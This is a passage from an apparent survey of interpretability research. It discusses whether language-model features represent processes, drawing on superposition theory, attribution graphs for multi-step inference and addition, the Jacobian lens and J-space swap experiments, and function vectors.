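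Sun and colleagues sort the dense features into several classes, which track properties such as position in a sentence, part of speech and the first letter of the next word. None of the classes is a reasoning process. The closest is a pair of features that correlates strongly with how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair makes the predictions less uncertain, but the effect is much smaller when the experimenters freeze the step that rescales the activation. The pair therefore seems to regulate the model's confidence, mostly through the rescaling step.

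Another class of opposite pairs, found in the middle layers, stays active over long runs of tokens, but the meaning of each pair changes from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered along such directions and had a language model judge which of the two concepts the continuation fitted. The verdict was "unclear" in 2 to 5 per cent of cases with examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent with examples from other texts. They suggest that these directions work like registers that hold the current topic, though they can't rule out a general meaning that people fail to recognise. A feature that stays active throughout a model's proof could be such a register, in which case the label "proving" would be wrong for the next text.

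### Computing with shared neurons

Storage theory explains how an activation can hold "mammal" among 100,000 other features, but not how a layer computes some features from others. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a simple task in which a layer must compute more outputs than it has neurons. The inputs are m on/off features, only a few of which are on at once. There is one output for each pair of inputs, their AND, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

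The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each pair and lets it compute ReLU(a + b − 1). The shared solution takes advantage of sparsity. With 2,000 neurons, for example, it would work like this:

1. Connect each neuron to each input with probability 0.1 and weight 1. Each neuron then has about 10 inputs, and each pair of inputs has about 20 neurons in common.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it is active only if at least two of its inputs are on.
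3. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

Suppose inputs 7, 12 and 40 are on. All the neurons shared by 7 and 12 output at least 1, and the few that are also connected to 40 output 2, so the average is about 1.1. For inputs 7 and 55, the shared neurons are active only if they are also connected to 12 or 40, and the average is about 0.2. For 55 and 56, which are both off, it is about 0.03. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in each case. Occasionally a pair shares too few neurons and is misread, and the published proof uses more neurons to make such errors negligible.

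Each AND now has its own direction, with equal weights on about 20 neurons and zeros elsewhere. Those neurons compute the AND together, and each neuron contributes to the ANDs of about 50 pairs. Removing one neuron would lower the reading for each of its pairs by only about a twentieth. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they compute all the ANDs.

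An AND can still be a single feature. A transcoder with 4,950 entries could imitate the layer, with each entry reading one pair and writing its AND, so the spread over neurons isn't evidence against a feature for each one-step rule. But even a perfect transcoder would have no entry for taking conjunctions, because the whole layer carries out that process through its bias and pattern of connections.

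Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights contains a readable direction for every AND. They conclude that being able to read a property from the activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. So a direction for "the last step failed and the problem is still unsolved" that looks like a marker of backtracking could be a by-product of random mixing.

### Several steps in a row

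Processes with several steps need several layers of gates. If each layer passes its small reading errors to the next, the errors can grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that clean up the signal. Each gate in such a network has a direction at the layer that computes it, but the circuit as a whole has no direction. Hänni and colleagues see weak evidence for such clean-up in GPT-2 small, where researchers have found plateaus around activations, within which small changes barely affect the output.

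A network can also skip the intermediate steps. Any circuit of ANDs and other simple gates is equivalent to a weighted sum of larger ANDs, so a single layer can compute the circuit's final output directly. The maximum number of inputs per AND doubles with each step, reaching eight for three steps and 1,024 for ten. For a short process, a network might therefore produce the result without using the intermediate results a person would expect. Searching for them would fail even though the network handles the task correctly.

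### What computation costs

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how small a network can be and still compute any ordered list of ANDs, given the right weights. They derive a lower bound by counting the possible lists. The 4,950 pairs in the example can be listed in 4,950! orders, so specifying one order takes about 53,600 bits, or about 6,700 weights at 8 bits each. If those weights form a single square matrix, the layer needs at least 82 neurons. In general, q ANDs require on the order of q·log q bits, so a network with a fixed number of square layers and fixed precision needs at least on the order of √(q·log q) neurons. A slightly weaker form of the bound holds even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs.

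Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It sends both inputs of an AND to the same randomly chosen set of neurons. A threshold after each stage removes the noise, so the results are exact and many stages can be chained. The basic version assumes at most two active inputs, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs.

The table lists the main results. It shows how the required number of neurons grows when the number of active features is fixed, omitting constant factors.

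| Task | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store q features | log q | Adler and Shavit |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of m inputs, each on its own neuron | a power of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| The same with inputs in superposition | √m, times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Run a deep circuit with m gates per layer | m^(2/3), times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute any ordered list of q ANDs, at least | √(q·log q) | Adler and Shavit |
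| The same, sufficient | √q·log q | Adler and Shavit |

The abstract of Hänni and colleagues gives m^(2/3) for the pairwise task, but their theorem proves the smaller figure of √m.

Hänni and colleagues' result is compatible with Adler and Shavit's lower bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues build a network for one fixed function, which has a short description however many outputs it has, while Adler and Shavit require weights that can specify any list of outputs to compute. If the lower bound applied to the fixed function, the roughly m²/2 outputs from all pairs of m inputs would need at least m neurons, far more than √m. The two constructions for deep circuits also use different methods. As *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes, d neurons can emulate circuits about d^1.5 wide with approximate linear readouts, and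 thresholding after each stage brings the capacity close to d².

A layer can therefore store exponentially more features than it can compute. A layer with 1,000 neurons could in principle represent an astronomical number of features, but under Adler and Shavit's bound it could compute only on the order of 1,000²/log 1,000, or about 100,000. A label for a process uses very little capacity, since it takes up only one more direction. Carrying out the process uses weights, and the number depends on how much the weights must specify. The bounds don't give an estimate for any particular process. Addition is one fixed function and may need very few weights.

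### What training finds

A construction shows that shared computation is possible, but not that training produces it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for it in small trained networks. One network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and learned to report whether both inputs were on in any of eight particular pairs. In the trained weights, the two inputs of each pair connect to the same set of neurons, which the paper calls a feature channel. The channel for inputs 3 and 11 has six neurons, and the one for inputs 9 and 13 has four. Neuron 4 belongs to the channels of four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 don't form a pair, and their channels share only two neurons, so the signal is weak when both are on. Other neurons, with negative output weights, help cancel that signal.

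Training spread the work for the eight pairs across shared neurons, even though this network had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Adler and colleagues suspect this happened because there are many more shared solutions than separate ones for training to find. They could also recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights, without looking at activations, by matching each input to the one with the most similar connections.

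However, their networks fall far short of the theoretical capacity. In a harder task with conjunctions of four inputs, errors began to build up when the number of conjunctions reached the number of hidden neurons, for layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. The constructions suggest that networks should be able to compute many more conjunctions, at least if they are large. Either training fails to find those solutions or they offer no advantage at this size.

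Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer to compute more functions than it has neurons. The layer has 50 neurons and must apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, of which two are active on average. When trained with the usual squared error, the network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved the hidden values for one input onto the neurons used for a second input, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input.

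So training can produce a network in which many neurons share the computation and each result has its own direction, but the outcome depends on the loss. An earlier version of this toy model seemed to compute in superposition until other researchers showed that it didn't. Language models train on a different loss, next-token prediction error, and these experiments don't show which solution training on it tends to produce.

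### How far the models apply

These theoretical models simplify language models in ways that matter for this question. Their features are Boolean and known to the designer in advance, but many quantities in a language model may be graded, like the continuous pressure to carry when adding numbers. The constructions also leave out attention, and Hänni and colleagues admit that their whole picture "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

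The theorems are also asymptotic, so they hold for large enough networks and may not be a good guide to networks of realistic size. When each input has its own neuron, the layer width in Hänni and colleagues' proof grows as the eighth power of log m, where m is the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that this power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but still far too wide for a real layer. For 100 inputs, the formula gives more than the 4,950 neurons needed to assign one to each pair.

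These limits weaken any claim that language models work like this. But a single working example is enough to show that a result can have a clean direction even though no single neuron computes it. A result having a direction therefore does not, in general, imply that one component computes it. Finding out whether a particular process in a language model is spread out in this way still requires tracing it.

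### Features that need more than one direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes features that need more than one direction, unlike those discussed so far. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, and so do the months. Each circle takes two directions, like the circle of hours described above. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if it can't be split into simpler features that are independent or never occur together.

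The circle makes a process easier to picture. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds 360/7, or about 51 degrees, then Saturday is at about 257. To find the day four days later, we add 206 degrees, which takes us past 360 to 103, or Wednesday. Engels and colleagues show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circular representations when they solve such problems. Adding days on the circle is a rotation, which is a relation between the starting point and the end point, so it isn't contained in either point or represented by any direction in the plane.

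It is less clear how continuous these circles are. Engels and colleagues report that the models' representations reflect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, find that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. Steering along the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps, and neither times of day, nor uncertainty about the day, nor natural text filled the gaps between days. This favours sparse dictionaries, because seven mutually exclusive states are close to seven ordinary features. But a list of seven features would leave out the order of the days, which is needed for adding days.

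Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. For example, if lines hold 80 characters and the current line has 74, the model should put an eight-character word on a new line. The model represents the running character count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. A family of sparse features divides this curve into sections, so one feature might be active around 40 characters and another around 60. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, nerve cells that are active when an animal is in a particular spot.

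The model performs the process through a series of geometric changes. It adds up the lengths of the tokens to get the position on the curve. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line, and later steps arrange the estimates so that a flat boundary separates "break" from "don't break". The dictionary represents the counts well by splitting them among features, and a single direction can represent the final decision because it is linear. But a list of active features would not reveal the twist the model uses to compare the count with the line width, so Gurnee and colleagues needed the geometry as well as the features to describe the process.

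Curved representations thus make a single feature less likely for anything that varies by degrees, including a process with stages. If a model tracked its progress through a proof along a similar curve, a dictionary would probably return separate features for the opening steps, the middle and the end. Each would look like a narrow marker, and a researcher would have to notice that they formed a sequence before recognising them as parts of one process.

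## Features that hold intermediate results: what traced computations show

Multi-step inference is a good test case because a question can require an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers can find this result in a model's activations and change it, they can also trace what produced and used it, and check whether any feature represents the inference itself.

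### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might simply have memorised a link between the two cities. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph from a transcoder with 30 million features and sorted the most important features into groups:

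- "Dallas", "state" and "capital" features respond to those words or their meaning. One "capital" feature is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong.
- "Texas" features respond to various kinds of text about Texas, such as texts about its laws and government.
- "Say a capital" features make the names of capitals more likely as the next word.
- "Say Austin" features do the same for "Austin". One of them is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas.

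The "Dallas" features activate "Texas", with a smaller contribution from "state", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin". The graph also has an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

The researchers checked this graph by intervening in the model itself. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative value, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals, mostly Albany and Sacramento. They also replaced the "Texas" features with features from similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland.

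| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of the new features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The second step works on whatever place it receives, as we would expect if "Texas" is an intermediate result. Features for places other than US states had to be activated more strongly, so those places may fit the circuit less well. Even this intermediate result is a group of several narrower features rather than a single one. The features in the "Texas" group have the same effect on this prompt, but their differences might matter on another.

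The rule that leads from Texas and "capital" to Austin is stored in the weights, like the rule for "mammal" above. Suppose "say Austin" needs an input of at least 0.8, and gets 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.5 from "say a capital". Only the two together can activate it. The rule then consists of these two connections and the threshold.

None of the feature groups represents two-step inference, and it is hard to see what such a feature would contribute. The second step, in which features combine "Texas" with "say a capital", could work the same way if the prompt were "the capital of Texas is" and "Texas" came directly from the prompt. The "capital" features come closest to representing an operation, because they determine which fact about Texas the model retrieves, but they would be just as useful for a one-step question.

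Because "Dallas" also has a direct edge to "say Austin", whether this is a two-step inference is a matter of degree. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs a genuine two-step inference alongside a shortcut. Their swaps don't show how much each contributes, because they set the "Texas" features to minus twice their normal strength, not to zero. If "Texas" normally adds 3 to the input of "say Austin" and "Dallas" adds 1, removing "Texas" would leave 1, but the swap leaves −6 + 1 = −5. The shortcut could be five times as strong and the swap would still switch off "say Austin". The researchers found such parallel paths on almost every prompt they studied. A feature that marked multi-step inference would therefore have to be active on many prompts that the model answers partly in one step.

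### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model adds 36 and 59 through two main paths. One works out roughly how large the answer is. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

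This method doesn't need the carried 1 of schoolbook addition, as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the model's answer in that conversation too, and found the same features. They attribute this to the model having learned to describe addition from written explanations, and having learned to add separately. Anyone who used the model's description to choose which features to look for would search for a carry that this computation may not contain.

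Some of these features have labels that sound like processes. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 carries out a small step: it responds to the two last digits and activates "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to entries in a lookup table. A complete table with one feature per pair would need 55 features, because the ten digits form 55 pairs when order is ignored. Ameisen and colleagues proved that a feature can't pick out a particular sum from digits that contribute separately, and these intermediate features get around that limit. Each lookup feature executes only one entry, so adding the last digits requires the whole table. Adding the full numbers also requires the rough path and a way to combine the two results.

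The lookup features are also active in contexts without a plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when a measurement will end. The measurement starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45. The same feature is active in academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a feature for a very specific process can work in quite different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that these contexts call for addition.

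The result of a step can also be either the final answer or an input to a later step. In (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 to get 27. Features for the type of expression steer the model toward the second use. The 9 is an intermediate result because the model uses it to get 27, so looking at a "9" feature in isolation wouldn't show that it is one.

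### Planned rhymes

Planning is even more abstract than adding, but the features Lindsey and colleagues found when the model planned a rhyme stood for particular words. They had the model complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

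The planned words seem to use the ordinary features for those words, which are also active when the model reads them. In the couplet, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break. So "rabbit" counts as a plan because of its position and its effect on the words that follow. Someone searching the dictionary for a planning feature could reasonably label this one "rabbits". However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may not have captured the plan.

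### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes chosen from a larger set of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. A process feature might therefore exist in a part of the computation that the graphs miss.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a varied set of prompts. They had restricted the set to prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. The error terms in an attribution graph make up the difference between the transcoder's output and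 that of the MLPs, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so the graph doesn't show any step that takes place inside them.

The fixed attention patterns are a more serious limitation for studying process features. In a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", antonym features seem to have much of their effect by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show. Lindsey and colleagues present the case as a kind of counterexample to their own method. The antonym features resemble function vectors and represent an operation, which is the sort of feature at issue here. If other features for operations also work through attention, the graphs will understate their importance. Anthropic's researchers have since developed a way to trace attention as well.

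The simple diagrams also depend on human judgement. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and the researchers group the features by hand. They do this before running their interventions, so they can't adjust the groups to fit the results, but a different grouping could divide the computation into different steps. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests an automated grouping method on prompts that include the Dallas and Oakland questions. When the places changed, 64 per cent of the early-layer features carried over, while later-layer features specialised in promoting a particular answer. The shared part of such computations thus seems to lie mostly in early layers, where the model is more likely to represent the question than to draw the conclusion.

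The interventions provide less independent evidence than they may seem to, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important check.

### Checks on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method another way, by applying it to a mechanism in GPT-2 small that researchers already understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. Earlier research had found neurons that, for each starting year, suppress earlier end years and promote later ones.

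Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features, an average of 79 active at a time. The transcoder predicted the right token 59 per cent of the time, and the graph contained many features clearly related to the task. But the most influential feature for the answer 18 mainly promoted end years above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that started in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted end years from about 10 to 30.

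The comparison appears in the neurons as a relation between the starting year and the end year. The transcoder instead has features that favor large numbers and others that cover a narrow range of years. If further features cover the other ranges, as Goodfire suspects, the set could perform the comparison together. The features are trained only to reproduce the MLPs' outputs together, so a process that looks like a collection of special cases in the dictionary may be more unified in the network.

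Graphs made from ordinary SAE features have done worse on the same model. In one attempt to explain five predictions of GPT-2 small, the most influential feature matched the predicted token in only two cases, a closing parenthesis and the word "question". The features that contributed most to those two features had no clear connection to the result. This was a small test of one algorithm, but it illustrates how a graph can contain meaningful features without explaining the steps between them.

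### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are not too large to trace. Researchers usually trace circuits through dictionary features because they expect otherwise. The paper studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". A good circuit for this task should preserve the model's preference for "have" over "has" when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value, and removing the circuit should eliminate that preference.

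Much of the supposed advantage of dictionary features over neurons came from how earlier studies measured neurons. Those studies used the MLP's output to the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap to SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, and about 100 could control the model's choice.

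They also repeated the Dallas experiment in an instruction-trained version of the same model. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Unlike transcoder features, neurons are part of the model, so the circuit needs no error terms for what a dictionary failed to reconstruct.

This result is compatible with superposition. In the constructions described above, about 20 neurons compute each AND, and each of those neurons also helps compute many others. Similarly, a circuit for one task can be small even if its neurons do unrelated things on other texts. But if neurons and dictionary features both yield small circuits, a circuit's small size is no evidence that dictionary features are the units in which the network computes. Even in the neuron version, a set of neurons rather than a single one carries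 out the step from city to state.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method finds intermediate results without training a dictionary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Their starting point is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each number of one activation would change each number of a later one. They average it over many contexts:

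J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at some layer and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts, and each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

readout = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

where W is the model's own matrix for converting its final activation into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, which the researchers call the readout of the Jacobian lens.

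Averaging matters because a direction can affect a word for many reasons. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in every prompt, and another raises it by 5 in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect in the rest. The second direction looks far more important in that one prompt, but its average effect is only 0.005, so the lens favours the first.

Each row of the matrix W·J is a direction for one token, so the rows form a dictionary whose entries are already labeled. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive strengths. They call the set of these sums the J-space. The sum closest to an activation is its J-space component, which never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the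 activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the readouts begin to make sense about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, they mainly reflect the next token.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes its title from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information consciously accessible by broadcasting it to many specialised systems. The summary links to commentary by neuroscientists and other experts on the comparison with the brain. The experiments bear directly on the narrower question of whether a feature holds an intermediate result.

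### Swapping what the model doesn't say

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the middle layers' readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", the researchers swap the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions. If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", they become 0.2 and 3, and everything outside the plane of these two directions stays the same. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6.

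The table lists the larger swap experiments. In the first three rows, a trial counts as a success if the model's top prediction becomes the answer that fits the new concept.

| What the researchers swapped | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken intermediate concept | 50 two-step questions | 54% success in Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5, 70% in Opus 4.5 |
| One part of the concept's representation | 90 two-step questions | 61% for the J-space component, 28% for the rest |
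| A country, month, animal or number | 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question | 76 successes, or 101 at double strength |
| The language of a passage | 8 passages, 4 kinds of task | Answers about the language follow the swap, but continuations of the text do not |
| The length of a line | 11 passages, 3 tasks | Answers about the length follow the swap, but line breaks do not |

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. The second step therefore seems to take place after the swap. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the readout of Opus 4.5 also shows the result of each step in the expected order: 21, 42, 49.

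For the second row, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all concepts. The J-space component contained only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but it had a much larger effect on the answers than the rest of the representation. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the success rate for the rest fell from 28 to 6 per cent.

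This comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, and the experiment measures an effect on words. The passages are a better test, because the same swap affects some tasks and not others. With a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read the question. When asked for the language, the model then said "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

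"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including those it did not affect. So the model can represent information in a form that it uses for one task but not for another. Finding "Spanish" in the activations therefore doesn't establish that it is an intermediate result in a given task.

The line lengths illustrate the opposite case, in which the model uses information the lens doesn't detect. When the model had to continue a text of fixed width, number words were almost absent from the readout, yet it broke its lines at about the right place. Swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to hold the count in a form like the curve described earlier and to turn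 it into words only when a task requires it. A search with the lens during ordinary writing would therefore miss the count.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers tested what the model needs the J-space for by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. To avoid deleting the answer, they did not remove any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with the widest band, while most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

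Fourteen tasks showed a similar contrast. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a text. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets. The researchers call the unaffected tasks automatic and the affected ones flexible, but they say they can't predict which group a new task will belong to.

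Removing the intermediate results would be enough to cause these losses, so they don't establish that the model reasons in the J-space. If we took away the slip of paper on which someone had written "Texas", that person could no longer find the capital, even though the paper does none of the reasoning. On mathematical word problems, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. This supports the same explanation, because the written steps supply the intermediate results, which the model's layers can still process.

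### Contents passed between processes

Most of this evidence concerns contents that one process writes and others read. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered four different questions with China's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic argues that a single edit could not have changed all four answers if each question relied on its own copy of the country. This is good evidence that the questions draw on shared content, at least for countries. Swaps worked less often for number words, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers in some other form.

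The same experiment relies on four processes that it doesn't locate. Something in the model retrieves a capital for one question and a currency for another, and that retrieval has to keep working for the swap to succeed. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues find that MLP layers amplify the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and that a small group of attention heads copies them from one token position to another. These findings explain how the same content can reach many parts of the model, but not what each part does with it. The researchers also don't know what causes content to enter the J-space.

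A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these words are related either. The researchers describe this as treating the workspace as a bag of concepts, and think the model may add structure that the lens misses. The order of the layers provides some of this structure, as it does for 21, 42 and 49. The lens also finds only concepts with single-token names, so a process without such a name could have its own direction and still be hard to recognise in the readout.

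Some readouts contain words for processes. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied a sentence about a painting, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared in earlier layers than "nine" and "seven". When it counted to five, "halfway" and "done" also appeared. These words may mark what the model is doing, or they may represent the topic of the instructions, and we can't tell which from a readout alone.

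The strongest case of a process represented as content is a simple choice between A and B. The prompt told the model that it had chosen A before and that the result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. Words such as "repeat" dominated the readout after a happy result, and words such as "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these directions between the two prompts changed the model's choice in both cases. The "switch" direction holds the result of one process, the assessment of the last choice, and determines what the model does next. But the prompt named both options, and the model could switch by answering with a different letter. A direction would have to do much more to make a model abandon a failed line of reasoning and start another.

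## Features that start or select a process

A few examples are often enough to show a language model what to do. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model has to infer the task from the examples and pass that information to the layers that produce the answer. Todd, Li and colleagues showed in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that a single vector can carry this information. When they added the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task anyway.

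### Extracting and inserting a function vector

Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", which don't reveal the task.
3. In these shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
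4. Repeat this for every head and every task, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The researchers kept ten of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They inserted the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

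The researchers built more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: naming opposites, capitalising words, naming a country's capital, translating into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J gave the desired answer in 5.5 per cent of cases, and the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2 70B, a larger model from Meta, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The tests used only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out.

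The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-J with 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means'. With the vector for opposites, the opposite of x appeared within the next five tokens in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the vector. With the vector for French, the model completed the sentence for "daily" with "tous les jours", and sometimes wrote the rest of the sentence in French.

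Not every task has such an effective vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two tasks on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". A vector for finding the negation word worked in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. A vector for identifying the words that the negation applies to worked in 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the answer format, although the models could do both tasks on these sentences after ten examples. Answer length can't fully explain the difference, because in GPT-J the second vector still had minimal effect when the answer was only the last of the negated words.

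It is also unclear whether a function vector exists as a unit in normal processing. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at one token position never transferred a task between prompts, although a probe could identify the task from the activations every time. Replacing activations at several positions together, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers, succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that function vectors work because averaging over many prompts gathers information that a single prompt spreads over several positions. Todd and colleagues also add together the outputs of heads in different layers, so their vector can start a task even if no single activation in an ordinary run contains that vector.

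### What a dictionary finds in a task vector

Researchers compute a function vector for a task they have chosen, so it may not match any feature in a sparse dictionary. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features with task vectors, which are closely related to function vectors, in Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model. They computed the task vectors by averaging the residual stream in one middle layer at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

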